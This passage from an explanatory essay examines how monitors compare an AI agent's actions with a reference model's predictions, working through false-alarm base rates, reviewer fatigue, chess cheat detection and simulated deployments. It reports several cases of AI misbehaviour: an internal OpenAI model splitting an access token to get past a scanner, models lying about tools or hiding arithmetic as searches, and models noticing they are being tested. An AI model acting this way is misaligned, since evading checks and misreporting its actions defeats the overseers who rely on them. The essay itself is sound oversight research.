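|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 36 | 26 to 46 | About 4 in 10²⁰ |
| 75% | 25 | 16 to 34 | About 3 in 10¹³ |
| 97% | 3 | 0 to 6 | About 5% |

At a hit rate of 64%, there would be too many mismatches for anyone to review them all, and the total would be a poor indicator of small changes. Suppose a new objective altered five out of every 100 actions, all of which the reference would otherwise have predicted correctly. The average number of mismatches per 100 actions would rise from 36 to 41, which is well within the normal range. At a hit rate of 97%, it would rise from 3 to 8, which would be noticeable.

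Counting mismatches treats them all alike, whereas a score based on probabilities, such as surprise, stays low when the agent takes an action that the predictor considered almost as probable as its first choice. Such a score works only if the predictor assigns lower probabilities when it is likely to be wrong. Bai and colleagues found evidence of this on GAIA, where Qwen3-32B gave its tool choice an average probability of 0.90 when the prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On support tasks with reasoning switched off, both averages were about 0.98, so the probabilities did not indicate which predictions were wrong.

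The shop's monitor would benefit most from knowing how often a healthy agent takes an action to which the reference gave a low probability, say less than 5%. *LEAP* doesn't report this, because Xu and colleagues scored only the predictor's single best guess. With a hit rate of 64%, such actions could be almost absent, if the agent usually takes the second most likely action when it doesn't take the first, or they could occur on every third step.

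### Predicting a more capable agent

More generally, a weaker model may not be able to predict a stronger agent well enough to serve as the reference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the problem with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Similarly, a trusted model that could predict every action of a stronger agent would be about as capable as the agent, and people might have as much reason to worry about it.

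A monitor can work without perfect prediction. A model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted about two-thirds to three-quarters of the actions of one with 32 billion, because much of an agent's work is routine. The predictor also receives the agent's real history at every step, so it may be able to predict later actions even when it could not have worked out the earlier ones itself.

The small model seems to predict less accurately on harder tasks. On TaskBench tasks of up to six steps, it got an average of 1.3 to 1.5 of its three successive guesses right before its first mistake. On the ten longest tasks, the average was 0.8. If the actions a weaker model fails to predict are also the ones that make an agent more capable, the reference will be least reliable for the actions people most need to check.

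Yudkowsky's account of the problem suggests predicting outcomes instead of actions. He calls the problem Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it hard to write characters cleverer than himself. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer grows less sure of its exact actions but can grow more sure of the outcome. A club player watching a grandmaster play a beginner can't guess most of the grandmaster's moves but can be almost certain the grandmaster will win. That confidence depends on the grandmaster trying to win, so if the grandmaster started losing on purpose, the club player would notice from the results without understanding the moves.

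The support tickets show the same pattern on a small scale. When the server processed requests together, only 1.3% of whole runs matched, but 37 of the 40 tickets received the same score for success or failure. A monitor that predicted outcomes rather than whole runs would have had far fewer mismatches.

It would also have had much less data, because each ticket supplies one outcome instead of about 14 actions. The outcome also arrives only after the agent has acted. Outcomes would reveal an agent that began to fail, but not one that still succeeded at every task while pursuing a second aim.

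Predicting types of action is a compromise between the two, but it can hide a shift between actions of the same type. Suppose the shop's agent pays a full refund on 30% of tickets, pays a partial refund on another 30%, and does something else on the remaining 40%. Full refunds then rise to 45% and partial refunds fall to 15%. A monitor that counts the two separately gains 0.078 nats of evidence per ticket, and by Lorden's formula it would detect the change after about 150 tickets. A monitor that counts both as "approve" would never detect it, because approvals stay at 60% and the divergence is therefore zero.

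## False alarms and the cost of review

The argument's second premise is that ordinary variation causes few enough alarms for the shop's staff to read each one with some care. Whether this is true depends on both how rare real trouble is and how good the monitor is.

Suppose that on one ticket in 100,000, the agent pays a refund that any reviewer would have stopped. Suppose also that the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of these harmful tickets and on 1% of the harmless ones. The shop handles 100,000 tickets in 100 days. In that time the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true ones, so the staff read about 1,100 false alarms for each true one. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any particular alarm is true:

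P(harm | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009

Fewer than one in a thousand flagged tickets are harmful, mainly because only one ticket in 100,000 is harmful to begin with. A better detection rate barely changes this. If the monitor caught every harmful ticket, it would still raise 1,000 false alarms for each true one. With the original detection rate, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce this to about 11 false alarms for each true one.

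(Researchers use "false-alarm rate" for two different things. One is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which is 1% here. The other is the share of alarms that are false, which is 99.9%.)

A shop that gets ten false alarms a day needs only an hour to review them, at six minutes each. A company with a million tickets a day would get 10,000 false alarms and need 1,000 hours of review daily. But true alarms make up the same proportion of alarms at both companies, and the shop's reviewer would typically go months without seeing one.

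### The same problem in computer security

The argument is well known in computer security from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so a detector should flag 20 of the million. If it catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is 58%. If it catches all 20 but wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are true.

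Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Some systems that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to meeting it. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour, which are more similar to a divergence monitor, had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period, so a high volume of alarms does not show that a monitor misses few attacks.

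### Raising the share of true alarms

One reply to the base-rate argument is to score whole episodes instead of single events. Axelsson conceded that someone using a stolen account would probably leave traces in many more records than the calculation assumed. An objective shift at the shop would also leave many traces, because it could affect every ticket from the day it began. The relevant base rate is then the number of shifts per year. If the cumulative score is tuned to give one false alarm every 100 days, and a real shift happens once every two years, the staff would see about seven false alarms for each true one. They would also have to wait for the evidence to build up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting for further signals before acting on an alarm in a computer network.

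Looking at whole episodes can also reveal a problem when each step looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. If the alarm is false, the user resumes the work. OpenAI has been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often but doesn't report how many interruptions were unnecessary.

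Another option is to add a second, slower check between the first alarm and the human reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports rare measurements from a working agent, the company's coding assistant. A fast model first decides whether to block each action that could do damage, then a model that reasons step by step re-examines the blocked ones. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

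Both of Anthropic's checks are judge models, but the shop could also put a slower check behind its divergence score. If the combination achieved the same rates, the shop would get about 480 false alarms for each true one at its base rate. This is less than half as many as before, but still far too many for an alarm to be good evidence of harm.

Anthropic can tolerate its false alarms because most never reach a person. The software tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The shop's agent could similarly ask for a photograph when the monitor blocks an approval. But this would also give an agent with a changed objective several attempts to find a version of the approval that the monitor accepts.

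A second stage can also combine several weak alarms. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested this in a company with more than 50,000 employees, and the combined model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. The shop couldn't run a similar test because it has no comparable set of known objective shifts.

The shop can also rank alarms by how much damage a mistake would do. Partnership on AI recommends stronger monitoring where the stakes are high and an action is hard to reverse. *From IT Security to Reality Risk* (Addington, 2026) turns this into a points system for digital twins that run supply chains. An action costing over $10,000 scores 50 points, and a physically dangerous one, such as opening a valve, scores 100. Low-scoring actions go ahead immediately, middle-scoring actions wait 30 seconds for a possible veto, and the highest-scoring actions need two people's signatures.

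In Addington's simulation, the share of valid actions blocked rose from 1.8% to 9.7% as the thresholds fell. These figures are only illustrative, because they don't match the points system as published. That system would treat each action the same way at the two lower settings, but the simulation blocked 4.2% of valid actions at one and 9.7% at the other.

The simplest version for the shop is to hold only refunds above $100. If one refund in ten is that large, and large refunds are as likely to set off alarms as small ones, the shop would hold 90% fewer payments. Smaller refunds would still count towards the cumulative score.

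### Causes and remedies

Many false alarms have causes that somebody can remove. Yang and colleagues found that at least 49% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 were correct detections of events with a legitimate explanation. Outside testers hired to probe the centre's defences caused 2.7 million of them. One persistent source of apparent attacks was an undocumented scanner set up by a member of the security team. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch argues that teams should group similar alarms and fix their root causes. For a divergence monitor, the causes of false alarms are randomness in the agent, errors in the reference, and legitimate change.

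**Randomness in the agent.** Even with a perfect reference, a healthy agent has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm on the 70-day-old coat. If 40% of tickets resemble the coat, they produce about 20 false alarms a day. The shop could run the agent again on each flagged ticket. An approval with a probability of 2% would recur in only one of 50 reruns, so if the second run refuses the refund, the software can refuse it without involving a person. The cumulative score should still use the first answer. Otherwise, if the agent began to approve 15% of these refunds instead of 2%, the second run would hide most of the change.

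If the shop extends its returns period over Christmas and nobody updates the reference, that one omission could cause hundreds of false alarms. The remedy is to update the reference, and until someone does, the software can combine the alarms into one. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules without this kind of throttling cause significantly more work for analysts, as do broad rules, which people write to catch more attacks. Reviewers' verdicts also help correct the reference, which is one reason to study false alarms as closely as true ones, following Erbacher et al. in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*.

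Legitimate changes, such as a new product line, a new returns policy or an updated model, can alter what the agent ought to do. The shop should keep a dated list of these changes and check alarms against it. Before a model update, it could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred tickets and have staff read the ones where the responses differ. This is safer than switching off the alarms for a week after the update and treating whatever the agent does as the new baseline, which would then include any fault the update introduced.

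### Frozen and rolling baselines

Many legitimate changes are too gradual to put on a list. Customers' habits shift, the range of products grows, and staff adjust the agent's instructions. A baseline fixed at launch becomes less accurate each month, but one that is updated regularly can miss slow, harmful changes, as it did in the simulation by Helm and colleagues.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends building a baseline from two to four weeks of measurements, such as how often the agent uses each tool or escalates a case, then updating it regularly. Weekly windows suit agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer windows suit stable agents. AWS warns that a fixed baseline "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

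According to the same guidance, baselines will catch gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising escalation rate. A weekly window can easily miss these shifts. Suppose the shop raises an alarm whenever the approval rate differs by more than three percentage points from the previous week's, and the agent's approval rate rises by half a point every week. The shop handles 7,000 tickets a week, so chance alone makes the difference between two weeks vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

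| Week | Approval rate | Change from previous week | Change from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | – |
| 6 | 63% | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| 13 | 66.5% | 0.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 26 | 73% | 0.5 points | 13 points |

The rolling baseline has only about a 2% chance of raising any alarm in those six months. By the end, the agent has paid more than 12,000 refunds that it would once have refused. A frozen baseline with the same three-point limit would probably raise an alarm within about seven weeks. But it would be just as likely to do so if the extra refunds were deserved, for instance because a supplier's quality was slipping.

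An attacker could also exploit a rolling baseline. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train a self-learning detector to accept illegitimate activity.

The shop could keep both baselines. The rolling one would catch sudden changes without reacting to old ones, and the frozen one would catch slow changes. When the frozen baseline triggered an alarm, someone would examine a sample of recent tickets and decide whether to replace that baseline. Addington proposes a similar rule for digital twins, in which the model updates only when the drift passes a threshold and a person approves. The dilemma remains because the person may approve a harmful change that looks reasonable, but they at least have to look at the whole change rather than one week of it.

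Research is little help in choosing between these arrangements. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays valid over time.

### From working hours to a threshold

The shop can set its threshold by working backwards from the time its staff have.

1. Two members of staff can each spend two hours a day on alarms, which makes 240 minutes.
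2. A case takes six minutes on average, so they can read 40 alarms a day.
3. Alarms arrive unevenly, so the shop aims for an average of 30. If they arrive independently, more than 40 will come in on about one day in 30.
4. Thirty alarms are 3% of a day's 1,000 tickets. Software finds the highest divergence on each of last month's tickets and sets the threshold at the level that only 3% of them exceeded.

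This keeps the work manageable, but it doesn't show what share of harmful tickets the monitor will catch. If one ticket in 100,000 is harmful, the staff would read about 3,000 false alarms, or 300 hours of work, for each harmful ticket that occurs. No shop would pay for that much work to stop a $120 refund. The review is worthwhile only if a single mistake could cost far more, or if the alarms might reveal a change that affects thousands of tickets.

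Agents that perform long tasks need a much lower false-alarm rate per action. At Anthropic's 0.4%, a task of 100 checked actions has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the software blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto. Some of those blocks were presumably correct.

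### What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

The six minutes per case are useful only if the reviewer is still paying attention. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this with 51 people recruited mostly through a university's computing courses and mailing lists. Each played a junior security analyst and judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Of these alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other.

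The group with more false alarms took longer over each alarm, 21.4 seconds against 15.6. Among the alarms its members passed on to a senior analyst, the median share that were true was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of this drop occurred because so few of the first group's alarms were true. If the second group had judged those alarms as it judged its own, only about 39% of the ones it passed on would have been true. Both groups classified about three-quarters of their alarms correctly, and the share of true alarms they caught did not differ significantly.

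This is mildly encouraging, but the sessions lasted under an hour and one alarm in seven was still true. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock on phishing emails, in which people did miss more attacks when 99% of the cases were harmless. At the shop, more than 99.9% of the cases would be harmless.

Anthropic's test came closer to those conditions. By default, its coding agent used to ask the user's permission before running a command, and users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

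Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with that check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and full-time alarm reviewers would probably do better. But if the shop's reviewers did as badly as the testers, they would stop only 12% of harmful tickets, even with a monitor that flagged 90% of them.

Hospitals have the same problem, even though their staff are trained and the stakes are far higher. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false, and intensive care nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, 58% of alarms got an ineffective response, such as silencing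 the alarm without investigating it. Training lowered the rate of ineffective responses only from 61% to 53%.

The shop could plant an invented bad refund in one of every 20 alarms to measure how many its reviewers catch. This would also make the reviewers more used to seeing bad refunds.

### Catching cheats at chess

Chess officials have used a form of divergence monitoring on human players for years. A phone can run a program that plays better than any human, and a player who secretly consults one will choose the moves it ranks highest unusually often. According to *Ken Regan ’81* in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the world championship finalist Veselin Topalov accused his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006 of consulting a program during bathroom trips. No statistical method existed for checking such a claim, and Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master at the University at Buffalo,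 volunteered to help and later developed one.

*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes two stages. The first, screening, covers whole tournaments and takes about an hour after the games finish. Software measures, among other things, how often each player chose the move a strong chess program ranks best, and compares the results with what is normal for the player's rating. Someone rated near 2100, a strong club player, matches the program on about 50% of moves. The rate ranges only from 39% for players rated 1400 to 61% for the world's best at 2800.

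Screening converts every result to the scale of 100 coin flips, where 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5. Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 250 moves in a tournament and matches the program on 150 of them. The expected number of matches is 125, with a standard deviation of about 7.9, so the player is 3.2 standard deviations above normal and scores 66.

Screening relies on broad averages, though, so it doesn't account for positions that leave a player little choice. If the opponent takes a queen and there is only one sensible way to take back, everybody finds it. The second stage, the full test, estimates the probability that a player of this rating would choose each possible move in each position the player actually faced. This takes hours per game. If the positions were unusually clear-cut, the test might expect 138 matches instead of 125, with a standard deviation of 7. The same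 150 matches are then only 1.7 standard deviations above normal. Regan most often finds an innocent explanation for a suspicious score. An early case described by ChessBase ended the same way. The accused player had matched the program unusually often, but many of the moves were forced.

Chess officials require very large deviations because they screen so many results, nearly 100,000 a year at events of FIDE, the international chess federation. The table shows how many honest results would exceed each level by chance if they were normally distributed.

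| Standard deviations above normal | Honest results per year | What Regan recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | About 620 | In the full test, strong support for other evidence |
| 3 | About 135 | In screening, a reason to watch the player |
| 4 | About 3 | In screening, a reason for the full test if the player is among the leaders |
| 5 | About 0.03 | In the full test, enough for a judgement on statistics alone |

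The normal distribution may understate how often extreme screening scores occur. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75, five standard deviations above the mean, while winning only four points out of nine. According to the table, an honest player should score that high about once in 35 years. Regan mentions the case as a natural outlier, and it is a good reason not to punish anyone based on a screening score.

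Even with the full test, the odds that a high-scoring player cheated depend on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in games played in person, and about one in 50 online. If every cheat scored above four standard deviations, the odds that a player above that level had cheated would be about three to one in person, using the estimate of one in 10,000, and about 600 to one online.

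A player's rating is also a rolling baseline, and it can lag behind a fast-improving junior, who will then look suspicious without having cheated. A careful cheat can also stay below every level in the table. Someone who consulted the program on just two moves a game would gain about nine matching moves over nine games, little more than one standard deviation.

The shop would have a harder job than the chess officials. Regan's test looks for a shift towards the moves of a known program, but nobody knows in advance which refunds a new objective would favour. Officials also have a rough idea of how many players cheat. Without a similar estimate of how often agents' objectives change, the shop can calculate how surprising a month of refunds is, but not how likely it is that the objective has changed.

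## The gap between the simulation and the deployment

Some alarms go off because the reference and the agent had different information. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order at 10:00 and finds that the parcel is still in transit. The reference makes the same lookup at 10:05, just after the courier has marked the parcel as delivered, so it predicts a different action. The third premise of the five-premise argument rules this out by requiring the reference and the agent to face the same conditions. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real conditions the sim-to-real gap. Its size depends largely on whether software resets the reference to the agent's real situation at every step or lets it run on its own.

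### Resetting the reference at every step

In a step-by-step comparison, the reference predicts the agent's next action, the agent acts, and the reference reads what happened before predicting again. If it wrongly predicts that the agent will ask for a photograph, that counts as one mismatch, and the next prediction starts from the real ticket. The shop's monitor works this way. It can also avoid the parcel problem, because software can give the reference the record that the agent received at 10:00.

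In a free-running simulation, the reference chooses each action after the first based on the simulated results of its earlier actions. If it asks for a photograph, a simulated customer has to send one, and every later step follows from that invented reply instead of from the real ticket.

Small errors can then compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem in systems that learn to imitate an expert. Suppose such a system makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when it is in a situation the expert reached. If it were returned to such a situation after every step, it would make about Tε mistakes over T steps. Without these resets, it can make as many as T²ε, because one mistake may lead to situations the expert never met.

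For example, someone who tracks whether a light is on by noticing each press of its switch might miss one press in 100. If a friend tells them the true state after every press, they will be wrong about once in 100 presses. Without the friend, one missed press makes all their answers wrong until they miss another. A formula that Ross and colleagues cite for this kind of problem gives about 29 wrong answers in 100 presses.

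Errors grow more slowly when the system can recover. For example, a customer who replies "I already sent you a photo" may bring a simulated conversation back on course. Errors can grow faster with a car or a robot arm, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes control problems in which they grow exponentially.

A simulated user can become measurably less like the real one within three replies. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. When the simulator read the real conversation before each reply, its replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's. When it wrote three replies in a row, each building on its own earlier ones, the score fell to 44.9, although the agent's side still came from the recording.

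A live monitor should therefore reset its reference at every step. But the reference then starts from whatever situation the agent has created, as it did when the agent prompted a customer to say that her old coat had arrived torn. An agent whose behavior changes may also create situations unlike any in the reference's training data, where the reference's predictions are least reliable. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy for this problem in imitation learning, called DAgger, in which an expert labels the right action in situations the learner reached by itself, and the learner retrains on them. The shop's staff could similarly label some of the odd tickets that its agent has produced.

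### Decisions without consequences

Resetting the reference also means that its own choices never take effect. For example, a driver waits at a junction while a van approaches, but a system running in shadow mode would have pulled out. The software records the disagreement. A second later, the system's next camera images show the van going past and the car still at the junction, so nobody finds out whether the van would have braked, hit the car or had plenty of room.

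Researchers call a test on recorded drives open-loop, and a test in which the software drives and its surroundings react closed-loop. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving systems that had been tested both ways. For seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path poorly predicted how well the system drove in a reactive simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that systems closer to the human's path always drove better. With only seven systems, that correlation could easily be chance. UniAD's planned path was closest to the human's, but it had the second-worst driving score, and the best driver, Hydra-NeXt, ranked fourth for closeness.

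One reason is that a recorded drive shows only one acceptable way to drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Scores that check for collisions and progress instead of distance from the recorded path did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But even these scores placed SafeDrive, a very cautious system, third on recorded drives, while it came fifth in the reactive simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, which the recorded test did not impose.

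A divergence score measures how much the agent's actions differ from the reference's, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted as the reference did. If the agent refunds the customer for the coat and the reference would have refused, the monitor can measure the disagreement, but the shop never learns whether the customer would have accepted a refusal or disputed the charge with her bank.

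### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published measurement of the gap comes from Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. It appears in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and in a longer paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

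1. Software picks random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind, another language model grades every reply, and the share it marks as misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
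5. After release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to recommend a restaurant and then asked when it opens. GPT-5.4 answers the second question in place of GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.4 makes up a web search result, the grader counts the reply under "lying about tools".

This is a step-by-step comparison with only one step, because every simulated reply follows a real conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

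The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, for which the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The data excluded business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results are about chat. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

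| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases and 20 behaviours, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any method that ranked them roughly would score well.

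Predicting changes is harder. Among the rates for types of disallowed content, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation got the direction right for 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got seven right. With the other behaviours included, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the actual rate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning of large changes than as a precise baseline, although nobody knows before release which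 rates will change.

The researchers also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. Even with those mistakes, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.20).

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if the calculation were a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their audit would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

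A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment doesn't match the real one. To separate the two, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- its rate in the simulation, on conversations that began with GPT-5.2 (the forecast)
- its rate in the simulation, on conversations that began with GPT-5.4
- its real rate after release

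The forecast differs from GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations only in the conversations used, so the gap between them measures the effect of changed use. Any gap between that simulated rate and the real rate comes from the environment, which caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies were generated with different software from that used to serve real users. They have since fixed this.

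The shop can run the same check on its own simulation. It would have the agent handle last month's tickets again in the simulation and compare the results with what the agent really did. Since neither the agent nor the tickets have changed, any difference beyond the agent's ordinary randomness must come from the simulation.

Changes in how people use a model matter more when the conversations are old. When the researchers repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six behaviours related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats contain little of the long, tool-based work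 in which such behaviour arises. Recent data also become outdated, and OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.5 system card that its forecasts reflect a particular point in time.

### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

A simulation can also give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2, using real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and for reasoning about how people oversee it, which they call metagaming.

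| Sign | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The conventional tests were often easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question. The simulation started from real conversations and gave the model few such clues. These figures are good evidence that the simulated chats looked real, although the two measures based on reasoning would miss any suspicion the model didn't write down.

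A live monitor that resets its reference at every step has an advantage because the reference reads the same real ticket as the agent. A free-running simulation has to make up what the tools and customers do, and the made-up details may reveal that it is a simulation.

### Simulated tools

A chat reply can be regenerated safely, but an agent's next step might delete a file or send a payment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent asked to run a program, for example, the second model wrote what the program would have printed.

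They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, not yet released, redid the last part of each session with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then read the real ending and the simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. With no extra information for the tool simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

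- the original session, so that an identical request could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 itself redid the sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This is stronger evidence than fooling a judge, because an invented test result can look believable and still report a pass where the real program would have failed. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a different judge might notice other clues.

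The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because the simulation will be most accurate when the agent behaves as it always has. Software can return the recorded result if the refund agent looks up order 4417 as before. But if the agent tries for the first time to change the bank account on an order, there may be no record of how the payment system responds, and the simulated response would be a guess.

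### Simulated customers

Free-running simulations of the shop would also need simulated customers, and several 2026 studies compared such customers with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

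The simulated customers were easier to help than real ones. They gave order numbers and other details at once, and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. If the shop set its expected success rate using simulated customers like these, a healthy agent could seem to get worse by as much as 14 percentage points on its first day with real customers.

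Subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the error varies. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited real people in four countries. With American participants, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time. The average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a correction that worked for one group would be wrong for the other.

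The closest case to the refund agent comes from the Brazilian bank Nubank. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared real and simulated conversations for four versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations and 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The worst version's average failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real conversations.

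Nubank uses the simulation to decide which versions to try on real customers, and it seems good enough for that. In a live trial, a new agent developed with the simulation's help resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human support than the old one. But the shop's monitor is supposed to detect a change of five percentage points in the approval rate, and a 12-point error in the baseline would hide such a change or cause a false alarm. Nubank's simulation also used invented responses in place of any tool that makes changes, so it didn't test the bank's real systems behind those tools.

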